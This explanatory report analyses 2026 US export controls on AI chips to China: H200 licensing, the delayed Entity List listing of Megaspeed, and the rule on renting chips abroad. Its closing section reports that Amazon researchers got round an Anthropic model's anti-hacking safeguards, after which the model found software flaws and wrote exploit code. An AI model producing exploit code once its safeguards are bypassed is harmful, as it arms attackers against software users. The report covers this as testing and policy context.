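The four named companies, all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after Commerce had approved their licences. This timing does not explain Tencent's approval, because the company had been on the list since January 2025.

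Commerce could approve sales to Tencent because the January rule excludes companies on the Entity List and military users as Commerce defines them, but doesn't mention the Pentagon's list. The two departments had different legal tests, and the licence depended on Commerce's. Defense could still have objected, and appealed if it lost.

The records also show how much the process relied on the applicants. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and links to companies under national security sanctions. Mast didn't say that BIS had approved sales to them, and neither company answered CNBC's questions.

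Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS said that several agencies take part in its decisions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought the figures showed some restraint, because the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and Commerce had approved about one in four. Some of the other applications may have been pending in May rather than refused, so the ratio is weaker evidence of restraint than it appears. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, said that BIS had seemed to approve licences "with little scrutiny".

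### How many chips reached China

Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the list of licensed buyers was still growing in July, while deliveries remained negligible. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing began approving imports case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licences were thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, and that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong counts as part of China under American export rules, so chips there can still qualify for the January policy.

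Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, Reuters reported. At about $27,000 per H200, the price reported when sales were about to begin, that would be roughly 90,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved by May. Huang had suggested that sales to China could eventually reach $50 billion a year, according to TechBriefly's *Nvidia mandates full upfront payments for H200 orders in China* (2026).

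The sales figure also casts doubt on the report that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. At the same price, those chips would be worth about $16 billion. Most of them may have been orders rather than chips in storage, or the number may be wrong.

On 17 November interim chief executive Colette Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. The halt came a day after Commerce published its rule on rented chips and less than a week after Huang's resignation, so political pressure may have played a part. Beijing's reluctance to admit the chips would also be enough of a commercial reason to stop shipping them.

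As of early December 2026, the US government had not announced that it was withdrawing the licences, and the January rule remained in force. The chip ban in the pending defence bill targets Blackwell-class chips, so Nvidia could still resume H200 shipments under its licences if the bill passed and China let the chips in.

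## Megaspeed and the year without new blacklistings

The Commerce Department added no one to the Entity List between 8 October 2025 and 23 November 2026. It ended the gap by listing Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, and six other Southeast Asian entities. US investigators had been examining Megaspeed since 2024. For most of the gap, a company in Singapore could buy advanced American chips without a licence unless its headquarters or parent was in China.

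### Thirteen months without additions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) was the last batch before the gap. It added 26 entities and three addresses, of which 19 were in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates. In *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calls the halt that followed a sharp break from years of American policy.

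The Entity List loses value when it stops growing, because smuggling networks keep replacing their middlemen. A static list also weakens enforcement, since all but one of the seven export enforcement actions that CSIS had counted in 2026 came from Entity List violations. BIS can also restrict sales through private letters to sellers, so the lack of new listings doesn't prove that it did nothing about suspicious buyers.

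Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 firms deemed security risks. Caputo and Curi say national security officials were increasingly frustrated by decisions to avoid antagonising China, and cite the Reuters story as an example.

Even without being blacklisted, DeepSeek needed a licence for Nvidia's best chips, as every company based in China does. But under the January 2026 conditions, it could qualify as a buyer or remote user of H200s. A listing would rule that out, and can also require a licence for ordinary American goods, such as weaker processors and network equipment.

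Some of the 100 firms may not have met the legal standard. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained in the October additions that, to list a company, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials can suspect a company without having that kind of evidence. But 26 entities had met the standard in a single batch, so it is hard to believe that no company met it for 13 months. A change of policy is more likely.

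### Subsidiaries of listed companies

A listed company used to be able to buy American goods through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. Commerce listed Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023, but it took another two years to list six of Inspur's subsidiaries.

BIS tried to close this loophole on 29 September 2025. Under the rule announced in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), any company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies automatically faces the same restrictions. Exporters must add the stakes together, so a server maker owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another is restricted even without its own entry on the list. A large minority stake doesn't trigger the restrictions but obliges the exporter to investigate further. The rule also covers companies owned by firms on a separate BIS list of military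 end-users or by parties under certain American sanctions, according to Linklaters' *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions*.

The rule lasted six weeks before the US suspended it and China suspended its rare-earth controls as part of a trade truce. The US suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce.

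On 9 November, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also extended, for the same period, its suspension of trade and investment bans on companies it had put on its "unreliable entity list" in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

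The suspension applies only to the ownership rule, so Commerce could have kept adding companies to the list by name. The timing still suggests that the halt in listings was connected to the suspension, because the last additions took effect the day before China announced its rare-earth controls. With both tools out of use, a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and expect neither to stop it.

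The ownership rule would have covered Megaspeed only if listed companies owned at least half of it, and no listed owner is publicly known. To restrict Megaspeed through the Entity List, Commerce had to name it.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. Buying those chips and renting them to customers abroad could be legal, but sending them to China would require a licence. Selling them to Megaspeed would also require a licence if its real parent company was Chinese.

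The official chronology comes from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), issued on 16 November. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

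The New York Times published a less flattering version on 9 November, based largely on unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises it and separates allegations from documents. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS officials to say that Kessler, the bureau's head, had allowed the company to contact them about the case. The officials declined to meet and forwarded the emails. Hours later, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce paused its inquiry at Justice's request.

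The connection was stronger in the headlines. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes the newspaper's opening lines, which describe investigators "deep into a monthslong investigation" when their work suddenly stopped. Caputo and Curi summarise the report as saying that Kessler stopped the investigation after Nvidia intervened. The halt did follow the lawyer's emails, but that doesn't show that the emails caused it. Months passed in between, and a request from Justice would be an ordinary reason for Commerce to step back, because prosecutors often want to control interviews and evidence once a case becomes criminal.

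Kessler's reported permission is still a problem for Commerce, because a company whose sales are part of an investigation shouldn't normally be able to approach the investigators with their boss's approval, even if the staff turn it away. A Commerce spokesperson said that the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and repeated that it had followed proper procedure. The Justice Department declined to discuss a continuing investigation. The joint statement doesn't mention the emails or a pause.

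Some former Commerce officials allege more broadly that the department under Lutnick failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. Singapore asked Washington for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance", according to a Washington Post report cited by Public Trust Tracker.

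A listing needs far less proof than a conviction, so the criminal investigation doesn't explain why Commerce waited to list Megaspeed. The company had known of the investigation since June 2025, when agents visited its premises, so Justice had little reason to ask Commerce to hold off for fear of alerting a suspect. The joint statement doesn't say that Justice asked for a delay.

### The push for a listing

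In autumn 2025, White House and intelligence officials began pressing Lutnick and his advisers to act, according to unnamed sources. The table shows what these and other sources reported from then on.

| Date | What happened | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From autumn 2025 | Officials warn Kessler about Megaspeed in meetings of departments' deputies. He answers, "That's a decision for the secretary." | Caputo and Curi, unnamed sources | Commerce says it has enforced its rules |
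| May 2026 | Trump and senior officials, including Lutnick, receive a classified memo. Bessent, Hegseth and Clayton press Lutnick and Kessler, who refuse to act. Trump approves action. | Caputo and Curi, unnamed sources | Commerce doesn't immediately comment |
| August 2026 | Trump approves action again | Caputo and Curi, unnamed sources | Commerce doesn't immediately comment |
| 5 November | In the White House Situation Room, Bessent asks why Megaspeed isn't on the list. Hegseth, Greer and Rubio side with him. Lutnick says he will look into it. | Caputo and Curi, unnamed sources | Commerce: "This is false" |
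| 5 November, evening | In the Oval Office, Lutnick alone opposes action. Trump says, "Let's get it done." | Caputo and Curi, unnamed sources | Commerce doesn't immediately comment |
| 13 November | Bessent says that Treasury, Defense, State and the Trade Representative had favoured a listing for months | Lotz, quoting him on television | Commerce doesn't immediately comment |
| 16 November | Trump says of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it" | Public Trust Tracker | The joint statement credits Lutnick's department with the investigation |
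| 23 November | Commerce files the listing | Federal Register notice | Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing |

PBS News reported that Rubio oversaw the drafting of the May memo, which warned that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang was in a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. Huang has admitted an affair but disputes that the executive is a Chinese asset, according to the same report. The government hasn't released the memo. Elon Musk supported new controls but has cast doubt on the spying allegation, Rhodium Group notes. These positions are compatible because a company can divert chips even if none of its employees is a spy.

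Accounts differ on when Trump learned of the intelligence. The New York Times reported that Rubio briefed him about it during a refuelling stop in Alaska on the way to China in May. Asked on 9 November whether he had known at the time, Trump replied, "No, I didn't hear about it then." Other unnamed sources told the newspaper that he had heard about it as early as October 2025.

Most of the account of the meetings depends on six people who spoke to Caputo and Curi. Some heard the discussions, and others were only briefed on them. Their quotations favour the officials who wanted the listing, so the sources may have had a reason to make Lutnick look evasive. Commerce's spokesperson said that Bessent and Lutnick "had no such conversation", but that denial doesn't address the reported approvals or the months of resistance.

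Bessent confirmed the main point on the record, that other departments wanted the listing and were waiting for Commerce. He is Lutnick's rival, but the other three departments could have contradicted him. Trump's remark that Lutnick "might have delayed it" adds a little support.

It is less clear what the three approvals covered. The sources described them as approvals of action against suspected diversion, which could mean a listing, a new rule, letters to sellers or all of these. If Trump never named Megaspeed in May or August, Lutnick could have thought he still had a choice about when and how to act. The sources dispute this for 5 November, when, according to one of them, others told Lutnick that the decision had been made and he should carry it out.

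### The listing and its grounds

Commerce filed the listing on the evening of 23 November, hours after Nvidia's board brought Huang back as chief executive, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Officially the End-User Review Committee made the decision. The notice gives one reason:

> "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion"

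Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List because of the risk that advanced computing products would be diverted to unauthorised users or uses. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that Commerce didn't state that Megaspeed had diverted any chips, or identify the chips or sites involved. Commerce could have claimed past or present involvement under the same legal standard. By relying on risk alone, it avoided disclosing evidence from a criminal investigation but left the central accusation unproven.

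The seven entities now need a licence for everything subject to American export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse their applications. This is much stricter than the controls on advanced chips because it also covers ordinary servers, spare parts and some software. The notice names Megaspeed's parent company in Singapore and its affiliates in the region, along with Swiftdata, MSFusion and Apex Enterprise Solutions.

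Apex is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and promises to pursue all legal avenues. The listing doesn't extend to Alibaba itself, for which Commerce had approved 75,000 H200-class chips by May. Reinstating the suspended ownership rule wouldn't change this, because the rule extends restrictions from parents to subsidiaries, not from subsidiaries to parents. Commerce considers an Alibaba company in Singapore too risky for an ordinary American server, but was willing to license far more powerful chips for its parent in China. Commerce may have specific evidence about Apex, or the licensing officials and the committee may have judged the group differently.

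In response to the listing, Malaysia's trade ministry arranged to advise every data centre operator in the country not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them with services (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). That could hurt Megaspeed more than the licence requirement does. An Entity List entry cuts off new supplies, but a company can keep renting out the servers it already has as long as it has a building, power and cooling for them.

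Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country's investigation was continuing and that he didn't want companies to use Singapore to get around American controls. The Justice Department had announced no charges against Megaspeed by early December.

### Lutnick's trade-war warning

In the Oval Office, Lutnick argued that acting against diversion "will start a trade war with China". China's quick response to the ownership rule in 2025 gave him reason to worry, and may well have made him hesitant to list even one more company.

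The comparison has limits, because the ownership rule restricted thousands of Chinese subsidiaries at once, while Megaspeed is a single Singapore-based company that denies wrongdoing and that Beijing has no obvious reason to defend. Listing DeepSeek or 100 other firms would have been much closer to what provoked China in 2025. Lutnick's warning therefore explains the general pause better than it explains the delay over Megaspeed.

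China doesn't appear to have retaliated specifically against the listing in the two weeks that followed. It extended its own suspensions on 9 November, after Trump had reportedly approved action but before Commerce had published anything, so the extension isn't evidence of how Beijing reacted to the listing. China did threaten countermeasures over the rule on rented chips, which came out a week before the listing and affects many more Chinese companies. If Beijing retaliates, it will be hard to tell which of the two measures it is responding to.

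The timing may also have reduced the risk. The listing probably came after Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, since Trump was due to leave for it a few days after the rule on rented chips came out, according to Rhodium Group. If Commerce had acted in May, it might have disrupted Trump's trip to China that month, but that would justify waiting only a few weeks, not six months.

China's decision on whether to renew its suspensions will be more revealing. They expire around 10 January 2027, along with the American suspension of the ownership rule. If both governments renew their suspensions, Lutnick's prediction will look wrong for Megaspeed, though it might still hold for a larger group of Chinese companies.

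### Delay without a refusal

Commerce filed the listing 18 days after the Oval Office meeting, so either the paperwork wasn't much of an obstacle or officials had already done most of it during the months without new listings. Either way, Commerce could have acted sooner, but waiting became politically riskier only in November.

A department that drafts the documents can get its way without refusing anything. If the sources are right, Lutnick never told the other secretaries that Megaspeed should stay off the list. He offered to look into it, check with the president and develop some options, so his opponents had no formal refusal to challenge.

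Treasury and the National Security Council avoided this problem for rented chips by writing the rule themselves, as BIS acknowledged in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). They would find it harder to take over a listing because Commerce chairs the committee that decides listings.

However, Lutnick may not have been defying the president. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 9 November, four days after the third reported approval, Trump said of Huang, "I haven't heard he's done anything wrong". Lutnick and Trump had also reportedly met privately about the chip limits, and they may be the only people who know what they agreed.

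It is also unclear whether the delay let any extra chips reach China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, before the reported warnings to Lutnick began. An earlier listing would have added legal force to that decision and extended it to every other supplier, including resellers with Nvidia servers in stock. Its effect would have depended on how much Megaspeed bought from those other suppliers over the next 17 months, and there is no public figure for those purchases.

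The committee's records would show whether any department formally proposed the listing before November 2026, and how long the proposal was pending. Senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees have opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Their party won control of Congress in the midterm elections, so they will be able to subpoena those records from January.

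## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company needed an American licence to buy a single H200 for an office in Malaysia, but it could rent thousands from a Malaysian data centre without a licence. Megaspeed's business depended on this difference. By the estimates given earlier, chips rented abroad supplied about 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute and would equal about 1 million H100s by the end of the year.

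*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), now requires a licence for large chip rentals. BIS will review applications case by case rather than ban these rentals.

### Why renting needed no licence

In January 2009 BIS advised that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The advice mattered much more once developers could train a leading AI model on rented chips. Chinese companies could rent even Blackwell chips, which Trump had refused to let them buy.

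US officials had known about the problem for years. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for public comments on customers who rent computing power to develop large AI models. Three months later Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but it hadn't finished that rule when President Biden left office. Even if finished, the rule wouldn't have covered a data centre owned by a Malaysian company.

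Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 addressed chip rental by restricting exports of the most advanced closed models. A cloud company could be aiding a violation if a customer trained such a model on its chips and sent it abroad without a licence. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask customers whether they planned to do this. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it "in the future" (*BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*), and the replacement came 18 months later.

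Congress also moved slowly. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for a bill to extend export controls to remote access (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*, 2026), but the Senate hadn't passed it by November. The bill's sponsor, Republican Michael Lawler, had told the House that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). If he was right, BIS needed a legal route that didn't regulate the rental itself.

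### How BIS can control chips that don't move

BIS found that route by regulating what a chip is used for. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

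American export rules count a change in an item's use or user within a country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item. A French data centre that bought its chips for French customers would therefore need a licence before renting a significant number of them to Alibaba. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current owner took no part in the original sale.

The customer's headquarters determines whether the rule applies, and the data centre can be anywhere. Some early coverage got this wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described restrictions on data centres in the embargoed countries.

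Compute is significant if the customer gets access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. For H200s, the sum is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide 757 H200s without this licence, but not 758. The limit is lower for newer chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B300 | About 60,000 | About 200 |
| Rubin | At least 140,000 | 85 |

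Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, so two racks would stay under the threshold and a third would exceed it.

757 H200s still provide a useful amount of compute. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing speed as H100s. A customer with 757 H200s gets 18,168 chip-hours a day and could repeat the run in about 154 days. But V3 is old by the standards of late 2026, and DeepSeek also needed chips for experiments and for serving users.

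The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows each user. BIS says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat".

### Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries

BIS also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS restored older licence requirements for a far larger group of countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

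The American exclusion applies only to the country requirement. An American cloud company that serves large Chinese customers from Malaysia needs a licence like anyone else:

| Transaction | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian bank buys 50 H200s | Yes, because of the country |
| An American cloud company sends 5,000 H200s to its Malaysian data centre for local customers | No, but the exporter must report it |
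| The same company rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because the rental exceeds the threshold |
| A French data centre rents 500 H200s to a Chinese AI developer | No |
| A French data centre rents 5,000 H200s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | No |
| A Chinese AI developer buys one H200 for its office in France | Yes, under the 2023 headquarters rule |

The rule therefore gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in all five countries, since a Malaysian data centre company has to wait for a licence and an American one in Malaysia doesn't. This advantage fits the administration's aim of having the world run on American technology. The rule may also simplify checks, because BIS can question and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one.

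BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It threatens them with import restrictions, tougher chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system, and says it may blacklist the foreign companies involved. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser (Marco Rubio currently holds both posts).

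### Stricter checks on chip designers

A company that can't buy or rent Nvidia chips could design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made that harder with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), after TSMC was found to have made chip dies that ended up with Huawei. Under the rule, factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for example with BIS's approval of the designer.

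The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country where AI chip imports require a US export licence. It is aimed at Chinese designers working through third countries, but it also creates more obstacles for genuine start-ups in Singapore or Malaysia. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security had given designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval.

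This part of the rule has little to do with renting, and it can work against the rest by pushing more Chinese customers towards Huawei and SMIC.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was far broader than its replacement. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exemptions for close allies and limits on how much compute most other countries could import. American companies and friendly governments objected. BIS announced two days before companies had to start complying that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), but left it in the regulations.

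From November 2023, Chinese companies needed licences for advanced chips wherever they operated. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the best chips into the same section as its worldwide licensing system. When BIS said it would not enforce the worldwide system, exporters couldn't tell whether the older requirement still applied.

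On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) answered that it did, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The article says Chinese companies may have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, but only about a year passed between the two BIS announcements. During that year, lawyers could have told exporters either that they needed a licence or that they didn't.

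The November rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on trained models, but both administrations let small quantities of chips through. Under the Diffusion Rule, exporters could send up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to one eligible buyer without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H200s. Chinese companies didn't qualify. Biden's allowance limited the chips shipped in a year, while Trump's limits the chips a customer can use at one time.

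### Who wrote the rule

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule's heading and summary name only Commerce and BIS, and both people listed for questions work at BIS.

A department normally presents a rule it publishes as its own, even if others influenced the draft, but Commerce said publicly that its rivals had written this one. BIS's choice to give away the credit is especially odd because The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported, before the rule came out, that it could help the department answer its critics.

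Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, read the line as a sign that Commerce had acted unwillingly. The line may also have been meant to tell Beijing, or companies that lose business, whom to blame. Neither reading shows who worked out the rule's details. The rule is 132 pages long and amends ten parts of the export regulations, so Treasury and the Council probably needed help from BIS staff who know those regulations.

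In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents, since BIS had promised to replace the Diffusion Rule long before the scandal.

BIS dated its release Sunday, 15 November, and filed the rule on Monday, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. Asked that day about the tension between Treasury and Commerce, Trump told reporters, "We're having a very good relationship with China right now", and said he understood both sides. His own National Security Council had ordered the rule, but his answer was a lukewarm endorsement and left open whether he would defend the rule if Xi objected.

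Commerce also regains control now that the rule is published. It runs the licensing process, in which Treasury has no vote, and the Commerce Secretary decides which countries to add. Because the rule calls for case-by-case review, Commerce could approve many rentals without changing the rule. John Moolenaar didn't account for this possibility when he said, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), that the most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

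### Finding out who the customer is

Suppose a company registered in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 H200s. The data centre's operator looks it up and finds that its only shareholder is a company in the British Virgin Islands, where owners' names aren't public. The operator can ask the customer who its ultimate parent is, but a front company will lie.

The data centre's operator can also see who pays the bills, where users log in from, and whether the customer has any staff or products that would explain its need for so many chips. The operator can't safely ignore these clues, because American export rules define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look.

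Honest customers can also be hard to classify. A start-up may have moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore but left its engineers in China. BIS expects data centres to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the embargoed countries, but the licence requirement depends on where the headquarters or ultimate parent is. A Chinese investor's 30% stake is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it may not trigger the requirement.

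The rule covers indirect access, so a data centre can't avoid it by renting to a middleman like Megaspeed that rents to Chinese developers. But the data centre may never learn who the middleman's customers are, and BIS has few officers abroad to check.

The recommender exemption could be even harder to police. ByteDance and Alibaba do run enormous recommender systems, but chips rented for that purpose can also train a language model. To detect this, a data centre would have to monitor what its customers' programs do, which customers with trade secrets will resist.

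### Splitting a rental across several sites

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to linked ones, meaning sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If a provider rents 700 H200s to the same Chinese developer at each of three linked sites, the total is about 33 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold.

The developer could instead rent 700 chips from each of three companies that don't know about one another. Training one model across all three sites would require the chips to exchange data constantly, and the network connections might count as linking the sites. Even then, each company would realise it needed a licence only if it knew about the others. Running a finished model is easier to split, because each site can hold its own copy and answer different users. The threshold should therefore hinder training more than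 running finished models.

Splitting rentals across data centres works poorly at the scale of China's biggest companies. Renting 1 million H100s in blocks of 757 would take more than 1,300 separate data centres. A small developer might manage with three or four, but ByteDance could hardly hide an operation spread across so many sites.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to each customer separately. Morrison Foerster describes it in terms of compute provided to "companies", which suggests a combined total, while the Wiley alert refers to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H200s in the same data centre, the data centre is over the limit if they are counted together and far below it if they are counted separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the rules for adding sites together to be key issues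 for industry comments. It suggests that operators consider keeping the chips that serve customers from embargoed countries separate from their other chips.

### Rentals that began before the rule

Data centres that were already providing significant compute to these companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

That is very little time, given that the H200 applications took more than half a year. A data centre has to *obtain* the licence by the deadline, so even one that applied on the first day could miss it. BIS will have to work much faster than usual, extend the deadline or decide which data centres to punish for missing it.

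The threat of future restrictions also has more effect on data centre companies that want Nvidia's next generation of chips, because they need to keep their supplier. It has less effect on a company that plans to use its present chips until they wear out, mostly for Chinese customers.

BIS also makes claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Data centres can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, as well as BIS's May 2026 guidance, which told genuine operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not need to stop their existing operations.

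BIS could reply that those opinions were about selling computing power, while the 2023 rule was about selling chips. That rule required a licence for chips that were *for* a Chinese company, even abroad. If a data centre bought 10,000 chips for a building that one Chinese company had already agreed to rent, BIS could argue that the chips were for that company from the start. The argument is much weaker if the data centre bought chips for many customers and later found a Chinese one. The 2018 export control law shields BIS rules from most lawsuits, so a court may consider these claims only if the government tries to punish someone.

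### Reactions and the next deadlines

BIS put the rule into force on 19 November without asking for comments first. Shipments already on the way get a conditional 30-day grace period. Morrison Foerster says companies had expected some of the rule but not all of it. The firm recommends that cloud providers, chip designers and factories consider raising their concerns with BIS, either directly or through trade associations.

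The governments of the five countries have reason to resent a rule that treats their companies as a risk but exempts American competitors operating in the same countries. They also have reason to cooperate, since their data centres need American chips and BIS has threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia and Singapore showed signs of cooperating after the Megaspeed listing, but they were responding to suspected smuggling and may be less helpful about rentals that were legal until November.

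China has threatened countermeasures and will have an early opportunity to impose them when its suspensions under the trade truce expire around 10 January 2027. That is more than a month before the deadline for existing rentals, so the two governments could bargain over the licences before any data centre has to cut off a Chinese customer.

Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January. It stays in force while BIS decides whether to revise it, and BIS doesn't have to make any changes. BIS took a year to publish a major revision of its first chip controls, which it also issued as an interim rule, in October 2022.

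## Controls on AI models: foreign access, distillation and open weights

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later.

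Chip controls are meant to limit the models that China can build. US policymakers have also begun to debate which foreigners may use American models, how to stop Chinese developers from training on those models' outputs, and whether Americans should run Chinese models.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

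Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Bessent about this on 11 June and said other developers' models worried him too. The next day Commerce Secretary Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

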